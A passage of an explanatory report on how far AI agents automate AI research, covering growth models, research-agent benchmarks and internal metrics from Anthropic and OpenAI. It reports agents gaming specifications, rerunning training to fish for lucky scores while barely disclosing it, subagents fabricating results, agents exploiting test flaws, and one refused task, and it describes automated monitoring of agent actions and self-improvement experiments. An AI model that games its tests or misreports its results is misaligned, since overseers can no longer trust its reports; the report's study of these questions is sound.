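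Here h is the growth rate of the time horizon, 1.93 a year in natural logarithms, or a doubling every 131 days. The share of that growth due to software, s, is 0.46, and the growth rate of research staff, n, is 0.86. The value of k, 1.31, comes from the lengths of METR's test tasks and implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. With σ at 0.61, the result is about 3.5, well above 1. But this calculation assumes that only a research task's length makes it hard for AI, and a short decision about which project to abandon may be harder than a week of coding.

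Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, varying all the inputs within their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Efficiency alone was too slow in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. The data are too weak and too old to treat the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is better supported, since efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

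Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion. Knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24%, and the growth of the time horizon, one of the most closely watched figures in AI, contributes almost nothing. Estimates of efficiency growth run from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The highest comes from the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, and the lowest counts only training improvements that work equally well at every scale. Figures for the share of work that AI does don't measure efficiency growth, but AI companies could narrow the range of estimates by publishing each year how much computing power their best models need to do the same research tasks.

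The model omits computing power for experiments, a large gap that Tadepalli acknowledges. Applying Ho and Whitfill's correction for this would cut the efficiency figure from 1.07 to about 0.36. The model also barely accounts for AI that chooses research directions better than any person, because it counts that ability only as a gain in efficiency.

### From more code to faster progress

Speeding up software research speeds up AI progress as a whole by less, because much of that progress comes from more chips. Suppose software and hardware each triple effective compute every year, so that together they raise it 9-fold. If AI then triples the pace of software progress, software contributes a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 a year while hardware still contributes 3, and effective compute grows 81-fold. That growth would previously have taken two years (9 × 9), so the overall pace has only doubled.

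In general, if software accounts for a share w of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, and software progress becomes m times faster:

progress multiplier = (1 − w) + w × m

Some estimates are close to an equal split between algorithms and computing power. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) attributed 44% of the time that newer models saved people on professional tasks to algorithms and 56% to computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) subtracted the part of the growth in METR's time horizon that larger training runs would explain, and estimated that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. The confidence interval for that estimate runs from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold, so the split is still very uncertain.

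*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, suggests estimating the speed-up in software research by raising uplift to the power 0.55. The remaining weight goes to computing power for experiments. An uplift of 4 means that everyone does everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings, which is worth more than having four times the staff. Software research would then be about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood credits two thirds of AI progress to software, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast.

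The exponent is a judgement, and Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, an uplift of 4 gives a progress multiplier between 1.3 and 2.1. Estimates of the uplift needed to double overall progress differ even more. Redwood estimates about 5 and puts the equivalent in the AI Futures Project's model at around 8. Anthropic had reported an uplift of 4 but thought doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood suspects Anthropic's survey measured something looser than a fourfold speed-up of all work.

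Code output is an even less direct measure of overall progress. Anthropic says its eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, developers' changes were an estimated 1.83 times as long when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write themselves, such as Kwa's example of a tool at METR for visualising how the tasks in a project depend on one another.

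The table shows how each conversion changes the eightfold increase. It uses Kwa's assumption that coding was half of the job, Redwood's exponent, and an equal split between software and hardware.

| Measure | Code taken at face value | If AI's code is 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 | 4.4 |
| Researcher uplift | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Pace of software progress | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Pace of overall AI progress | 1.4 | 1.25 |

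These figures could also be too low, because they assume that AI helps only with coding. If it also made the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, the uplift in the first column would be 3.2. Kwa's central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5.

Research can be very fast even when the multiplier from AI is modest, because that multiplier excludes the effect of buying more chips. In Kwa's example, a company's computing power grows 8-fold in two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. AI's contribution only doubles the pace of research, but the additional chips bring it to about 5 times what it was, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

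## Controlled tests of AI agents doing AI research

Controlled tests supply some of the figures used in growth models for how much of AI research an AI system can do and how well. Researchers give an AI agent a problem and a budget, then compare its results with what people have achieved. The tests published in 2026 range from speeding up a piece of code to writing a conference paper. Agents generally did worse when they had to define more of the problem themselves.

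### Reaching a goal that someone else has set

Anthropic repeats one test each time it releases a model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without breaking it, which a fixed set of checks confirms. It rewrites the code, times a run and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

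Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Its engineers have presumably removed most of the waste from the code that trains its leading models, so a 52-fold gain there is unlikely. The human figure also reflects at most a day's work, and a person with a month might get much further. The comparison between models is more informative because they all faced the same task.

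Some problems of this kind are harder to improve on because people have already competed over them. In a "speedrun", competitors try to train a small network to a set standard in the shortest time. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tried to beat the best existing solution for an image-recognition network on a single chip. According to the title, Fable 5 was state of the art ("SOTA") at both the speedrun and specification gaming, which means meeting the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose.

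Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI models and training tools, tested AI agents on autonomous research without internet access. It suspected that agents in its earlier experiments had come up with few new ideas because they paid too much attention to changes other people had already proposed. Even without the internet, no agent produced a fundamentally new method. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results.

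### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* separates choosing experiments from running them. The model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a standard AI chip, and must finish within five days.

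Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent, at least two on each task. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind and spent 4 to 16 hours reading up on the subject beforehand. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The benchmark uses only the best human attempt at each task. If that attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

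The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes its multiplier. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including the expert's pay.

The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months up to December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. Their final scores, measured against the experts', have doubled at a steady rate of about every 15 months throughout. One likely explanation is that progress slows during an attempt. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on tiny gains, a slightly better model can match the expert's final score in half the time and still finish only a little ahead. The multiplier is therefore good evidence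 that AI can save computing power, but weaker evidence that it can get results that people can't.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Models are getting better at a related skill, predicting an experiment's score before anyone runs it, which can make running it unnecessary. On 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

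*TasteVal* also used an AI system to sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None contained a component missing from the existing literature, but none of the human submissions did either. About 72% of them combined known methods, and 20% only tuned an existing recipe. The lack of inventions may therefore reflect the tasks and the short time limit as much as the limits of AI.

Every task comes with a clear score, which researchers often lack. In four of the tasks, *TasteVal* hid the scoring method from two models and told them only that a score existed. Their multipliers fell by roughly half. Claude Opus 5.0's fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few for that drop to be statistically significant. The experts used for comparison had seen the scores, so the lower multipliers understate how the models would do against experts who had not.

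Anthropic tested similar judgement on its researchers' real work. It looked at sessions from early 2026 in which researchers and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 with a moment when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

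Those percentages come from moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If 64% and 20% held for all decisions of each kind, a researcher would have to choose badly about two thirds of the time before Mythos Preview's suggestions were better more than half the time. Nobody carried out the suggestions, so the judge had to guess what the results would have been.

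Choosing between whole projects seems harder still. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, against 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human expert. The experts often disagreed at first, and the benchmark kept only the pairs on which they felt strongly after discussion, so many of the harder choices may have no reliable answer.

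### Carrying out a whole project

In Anthropic's supervision study, described earlier, agents closed 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

The agents put in 800 hours, whereas two people each working a 40-hour week would put in 80. The computing cost $18,000, or only about $22 an hour, so the agents' ability to run for long periods is a real advantage. But a long search for a high score can also find methods that suit the test better than the underlying problem. That may be one reason the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

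*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a harder test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The published method, SDPO, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

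Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method but made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15%, and Sol seems to have reached that result by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own. A company that used these agents would have to spend some of the time it saved on checking their work.

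A lack of ideas cannot fully explain the failure, because the agents struggled to carry out a good idea even when somebody else had supplied it. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any agent, though it was still below the paper's. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 could not match the paper's score even when Epoch AI gave it the text.

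The comparison is demanding. Epoch AI chose SDPO because it had worked, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have invented it either. A result from one paper is better evidence of how far agents are from a notable human success than of how they compare with a typical researcher.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set agents no numerical target. Instead, they gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the kind of data a model receives. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, additional computing power and internet access. The original authors then graded the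 agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. Twelve of the study's collaborators had predicted a median 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the authors' early ideas.

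The agents' problems began when those hypotheses seemed to fail. The agent on the persona project had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then argued that no good detector could exist. Its reviewer called that inference "a huge leap". AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons human reviewers later gave. The agents added caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

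Unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test, these agents did not significantly misrepresent their results. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, perhaps too readily. When subagents made up results, the main agent caught the fabrications.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some members of the core team, which includes Narayanan, are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the design. No person attempted the same question in six days, so the study shows only that the agents missed the standard of a top conference. However, one project ran into most of the same problems when it was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program, so the original software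 probably did not cause them.

### Whether an improved agent is better at improving agents

None of these tests checks whether AI's improvements help it make further improvements, which is the step that could make progress accelerate. An experiment by the company Weco AI comes closest. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one research agent rewrite another agent's harness, the code that controls what the underlying model sees, which attempts it builds on and how it checks its work. They left the models themselves unchanged.

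The AIDE² system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for various AI research tasks on a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent reads the results and rewrites the inner agent. The system keeps a rewrite only if it achieves the best score so far on data that the inner agent cannot see. Because the budget is fixed, a higher score has to come from better use of resources.

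In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. One useful change gave the model short summaries of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on some benchmarks. The final agent also matched or beat the commercial agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting.

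The improved agent also exploited flaws in tests less often. On a separate set of programming tasks, it did so 32% of the time, compared with 55% for the starting agent. Nobody had selected for this, so automated improvement does not have to make an agent less trustworthy. The effect might have been different if the system had judged rewrites by the scores the inner agent could see.

Weco's commercial agent did all the rewriting during the eight days. The improved agent never took over, so the main run did not complete the feedback loop. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, with six new runs that all started from the same inner agent. The best agent from the first 50 steps did the rewriting in three of them, and the commercial agent did it in the other three.

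The test did not show that the improved agent was any better at improving agents. Its runs ended with an average score of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the commercial agent. It approached its final score in about 20 steps, while the commercial agent took about 40. This could be a real advantage, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs with each agent inconclusive, and more runs would have been too expensive.

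The similar final scores are weaker evidence against acceleration than they seem. The main run also ended close to 0.78, so there may be little left to gain from rewriting the harness without changing the model inside it. If so, even a much better rewriter would finish with about the same score, and how quickly it got there would be a more useful measure. The test also used an agent from midway through the main run, and nobody has tested the final one.

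### Why the results disagree

The tests used different human comparisons, from a few hours of one person's work to the standard of a leading conference.

| Test | Score available during the work | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training code | Yes | A skilled person, four to eight hours | 52 times faster, against 4 |
| *TasteVal* | Yes | Best of at least two experts on each task, same budget | 2.3 times as efficient |
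| Anthropic's supervision study | Yes | Two researchers, about a week | 97% of the gap closed, against 23% |
| InnovationEval | Yes | A successful published method | 15% of the human gain for one agent, no improvement for the other |
| Kirgis and colleagues' two papers | No | Standard of a top conference | Both rejected |

A score helps agents a great deal, because they can try far more ideas than a person would have patience for. But the agents in InnovationEval had a score and still failed, so it is not enough on its own. They were competing with an idea already known to work, and the existing method probably had fewer obvious flaws to fix than Anthropic's training code.

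The models also differed. Opus 4.8, which failed to write an acceptable paper, was also somewhat less efficient than the best experts at choosing experiments, with a multiplier of 0.84 on *TasteVal*. Opus 5.5 might do better. Prompts and agent software also matter. *TasteVal* found no cheating in the strongest models' official submissions and credits this partly to careful instructions and task design.

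The speed and clarity of feedback explain these results better than the common summary that AI can execute research but cannot judge what to research. That summary is roughly right for the two rejected papers, where the engineering was sound and the decisions were poor. But *TasteVal* shows that a model can choose experiments well when it quickly learns how each one turned out, and InnovationEval shows that agents can fail at execution even with a good plan. An agent that tries a faster piece of code learns within minutes whether it worked, but if it abandons a line of research, it may never find out that the line was the right one. Real work includes both kinds of task, and in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) the estimated success rate on internal tasks of two to four hours was 46%.

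How much agents' weak points matter depends on what drives AI progress. Anthropic argues that big new ideas, such as the transformer, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at much of that work. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, agents that never invent anything could still make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. But the judgement needed to run a large company's research could be a bottleneck even when every idea is incremental.

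### From test results to a company's pace

A high score on these tests does not translate directly into faster progress at a company. Each *TasteVal* task runs on one chip, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. A frontier company runs experiments on thousands of chips, waits weeks for some of the results and has to coordinate many teams. It also has to decide which problems to use its chips on, whereas the tests' designers choose the problems for the agents.

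*TasteVal* shows how much predictions of self-sustaining AI progress depend on their assumptions. It applies its trend in AI's ability to choose experiments to a model by Cunningham and colleagues, assuming that this ability improves just as fast in frontier research. If AI directs every experiment and the company spends nothing on human researchers, software progress sustains itself for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still goes to people, this holds for only the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

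The tests are also becoming outdated quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI systems' research abilities are getting harder to measure.

A more direct way to measure how much AI helps is to choose at random which tasks people may use it for. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. When AI was allowed, they mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

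The slowdown result is now out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could manage software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and within a year Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks. The developers' mistaken belief is still relevant, because much of the evidence for large gains comes from asking people. Anthropic cites METR's finding as a reason to think its own staff's estimate of a fourfold uplift was too high.

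METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) estimates that, in a follow-up trial, developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks that AI would have helped with most. It gets harder to recruit developers for a control group as AI becomes more useful, and METR decided to change the trial's design.

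Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when METR later studied Anthropic, it gave little weight to staff estimates of their own speed-up, partly because individual gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Even a perfect randomised trial of separate tasks would measure only those individual gains.

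## What companies' internal records show

The leading companies keep detailed records of their daily work and have begun to publish some of them. OpenAI sorts its records into inputs (agents, staff, data and chips), the process that turns them into better models, and outputs (gains in what the models can do). Input figures measure only how heavily staff use AI. Process figures, such as the share of tasks that agents finish, help show how fast research moves, though each has gaps. The records also give some idea of how much of the work people still direct.

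### How heavily staff use agents

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August that researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and by October $2,400 worth. At the 90th percentile, use reached $23,000 a day. These figures count everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure.

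OpenAI also counts agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent running. Before June, its research agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day in October, 11 times as many as in May. If staff work five days in seven, that is about 8 per human workday, so use more than doubled in roughly two months. Researchers reach these totals by running several agents at once, and at busy times two thirds of them had four or more running.

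This growth does not show that research sped up. An agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful, and it may run longer because it is stuck. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that "output" for the typical research employee rose 124-fold from December, but in context the figure describes agent use. OpenAI does not claim that its research became 124 times as productive, and it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these counts.

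In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company also reports that in one week in July, about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety work, or about 12% counting only AI-driven research. OpenAI reports that documented staff time on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September. These figures don't show whether safety work is keeping up, which depends on what the time and chips produce.

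### What the code figures count

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. This figure covers lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, since the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

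The eightfold rise in code merged per engineer is better evidence of a speedup than Claude's share of the code, which would have risen sharply even if Claude had only taken over the typing and the company's output had stayed the same. The timing of the increase suggests that AI caused it. Lines per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic does not reward staff for writing more lines.

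The value of the additional code is harder to measure. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic cites the project as work that would not have happened without Claude, so the company did not save four years of work. The fixes were useful, but a line count does not distinguish them from code that helps build the next model. A commenter on Kwa's analysis of the eightfold figure described a similar limit in product development, where testing ideas had become quicker and cheaper but good ideas turned up about as often as before.

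More code also takes more time to review. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reading colleagues' changes would need 40 hours to read eight times as much with the same care. The eightfold figure counts only code that Anthropic has already merged, so either staff now spend far more time reviewing or each line gets less human attention. Anthropic's automated reviewer partly relieves this bottleneck. Many staff also think Claude's code, which was worse than human code in late 2025, is now about as good, though not all of them agree.

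Review is not the only queue. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company has the capacity to pursue.

### A scale for automation

Code is only one part of AI research. To track the rest, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that people do at leading AI companies. It is named after O\*NET, an American database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 jobs but is too vague about computer science to be much use here.

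Epoch AI groups the tasks into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. It rates how much current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic calls these levels AL0 to AL5. The last column of the table gives an invented example of how one job, looking after a training run, might go at each level.

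| Level | What AI contributes | Looking after a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | An engineer watches the run and restarts it after a crash |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional convenience, such as looking something up | The engineer asks AI what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | Faster or better work on parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the run's progress, and the engineer watches the plots |
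| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task under close direction | The engineer spots a fault, and AI searches the logs and writes the fix that the engineer asks for |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task from a general request, with a person supervising and approving | The engineer asks AI to keep the run healthy, and it finds a fault and prepares a fix for approval |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | AI notices the fault, fixes it and resumes the run without asking anyone |

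Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective. The task list is also based on how people do research now, and AI systems may not need some of the steps, such as writing a memo to summarise findings for colleagues. No one knows which tasks AI would have to take over before progress accelerated sharply.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic used the scale to build its R&D Automation Index. By August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

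Anthropic's index uses records of what people and agents did, including internal Slack messages. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that in July the company sampled 20% of the activity each week and that an agent running on Claude classified 15,000 tasks. People who hand over their old tasks may take up new ones that AI cannot do, so an index that followed only the old tasks could overstate automation. Anthropic therefore also compared the results with a basket of tasks from January and found no increase in entirely new human tasks.

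Claude does much of the rating of its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The rater could credit Claude for work that a person steered in an unrecorded conversation. It could also miss routine AI help that staff no longer mention. A constant bias could not easily produce the rise from 1% to 26%, but a change in what people write down might account for part of it. If people outside the company rated a random sample of the same tasks, their disagreements with Claude would show how large the problem is.

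The boundary between levels can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a rater says that AI leads a task once it does 70% of the work. If AI's share of a typical task grew from 60% to 75%, the index could jump from near zero to a large number, although AI was contributing only a quarter more.

The index also does not show how much time AI saves, because the same percentages are consistent with different speed-ups. Suppose the percentages matched how staff used to divide their working hours. If the 26% of work that AI leads now took no time and the rest took as long as before, the overall speed-up would be 1.35 by Amdahl's law. If AI also doubled the speed of the 64% or so at AL3, the speed-up would be 2.4.

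### How often agents finish the work

Success rates are more useful for judging research speed, because researchers do not have to do the tasks that agents finish. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's estimate of agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The rates varied more between kinds of work than over those seven months. The table combines OpenAI's published figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data.

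| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

These differences make the trend harder to interpret, as OpenAI acknowledges, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grew from 30% to 70% of delegated tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 63% without any improvement in the agents. The trend could also understate the agents' improvement, since OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating longer and more demanding work. Running a fixed set of old tasks again with each new model would show how much the agents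 themselves had improved.

For the September report, OpenAI also used an AI classifier, which estimated how long each task would take a person and looked for evidence of how the task had turned out. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. If those are mostly open-ended research problems, where success is hard to recognise, the published rates make agents look better at research than they are.

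Even a modest success rate can change what is worth delegating. Suppose a task takes three hours and a person has to redo it from scratch whenever the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, delegation saves an average of 41 minutes, before subtracting the time spent writing instructions and checking the result. At 46%, it saves 83 minutes. If instructions and checking take an hour, delegation loses 19 minutes on average at the lower rate and saves 23 at the higher one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so checking may well take that long.

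Agents can also save time on tasks that they cannot finish alone. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This helps explain why OpenAI could announce that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" even though agents working alone still failed at most tasks of that length. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and its definition includes no minimum success rate.

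Anthropic reports a much higher success rate. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in the company's coding sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude judged each session and counted it as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long they would take a person, so the two rates cannot be used to judge which company's agents are better.

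One of Anthropic's examples shows how AI can speed up research by fixing technical problems. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. The total time saved could be much greater than the engineer's alone, because everyone waiting for those jobs could get back to work sooner.

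### Experiments and requests for help

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI, another indicator of research speed, was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal, and more chips allow more experiments with or without agents. The count also doesn't distinguish important experiments from pointless ones.

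Researchers at OpenAI also ask their colleagues for help less often. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. This indirect evidence suggests that researchers spend less time waiting for help and that the people who used to answer have more time for other work.

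### Who has the ideas

OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into Epoch AI's categories. Use grew in every category between January and August. Research and infrastructure code remained the largest share, and high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. However, the volume of text is a poor guide to influence. A decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the project's code runs to thousands of lines, so planning would look small even if agents did a lot of it.

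OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Researchers working on pretraining, the long first stage of training, credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had come up with the main idea but found that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, still credited people with every idea they named.

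These accounts come from people judging their own originality, so they may understate what Codex did. An idea that emerges from a long conversation may also have no clear author. The researchers thought they were better than agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but one had no confidence that this advantage would last.

People watch only a small part of what the agents do. An automated monitor at Anthropic checks agents' actions before they take effect. It examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Staff also see the results of the tasks they assign, but probably no human looks at most of the steps in between.

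### What staff think their agents are worth

Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The median uplift they reported was 4. The comparison covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless, which sensibly excludes extra tools and tidying up done only because AI was available. But many of the staff no longer worked without AI, so the accuracy of their answers depends on how well they could imagine doing so.

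Later estimates were much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months before, staff had reported half that for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. By Redwood Research's rough conversion, if staff really were 12 times as productive, overall AI progress would be about 2.9 times as fast. That is near the top of METR's range for Anthropic's actual pace, and METR's central estimate corresponds to staff being only about 5 times as productive.

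OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer with a flattering guess. Among 101 respondents, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Someone who gives up 40% of headcount is accepting six colleagues with agents in place of ten without them, which values each person with agents at about 1.7 people without. That is far below the figure of 4 from Anthropic's survey, even though OpenAI's staff were using newer models.

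The real gain could be larger than 1.7, because people may dislike trading away colleagues even hypothetically, and losing 40% of a team would disrupt its work for much of the three months. It could also be smaller, since a team that had to shrink would try to keep its most productive members. The staff were willing to give up a smaller share of their chips than of their colleagues, which fits the view that computing power tightly limits AI research.

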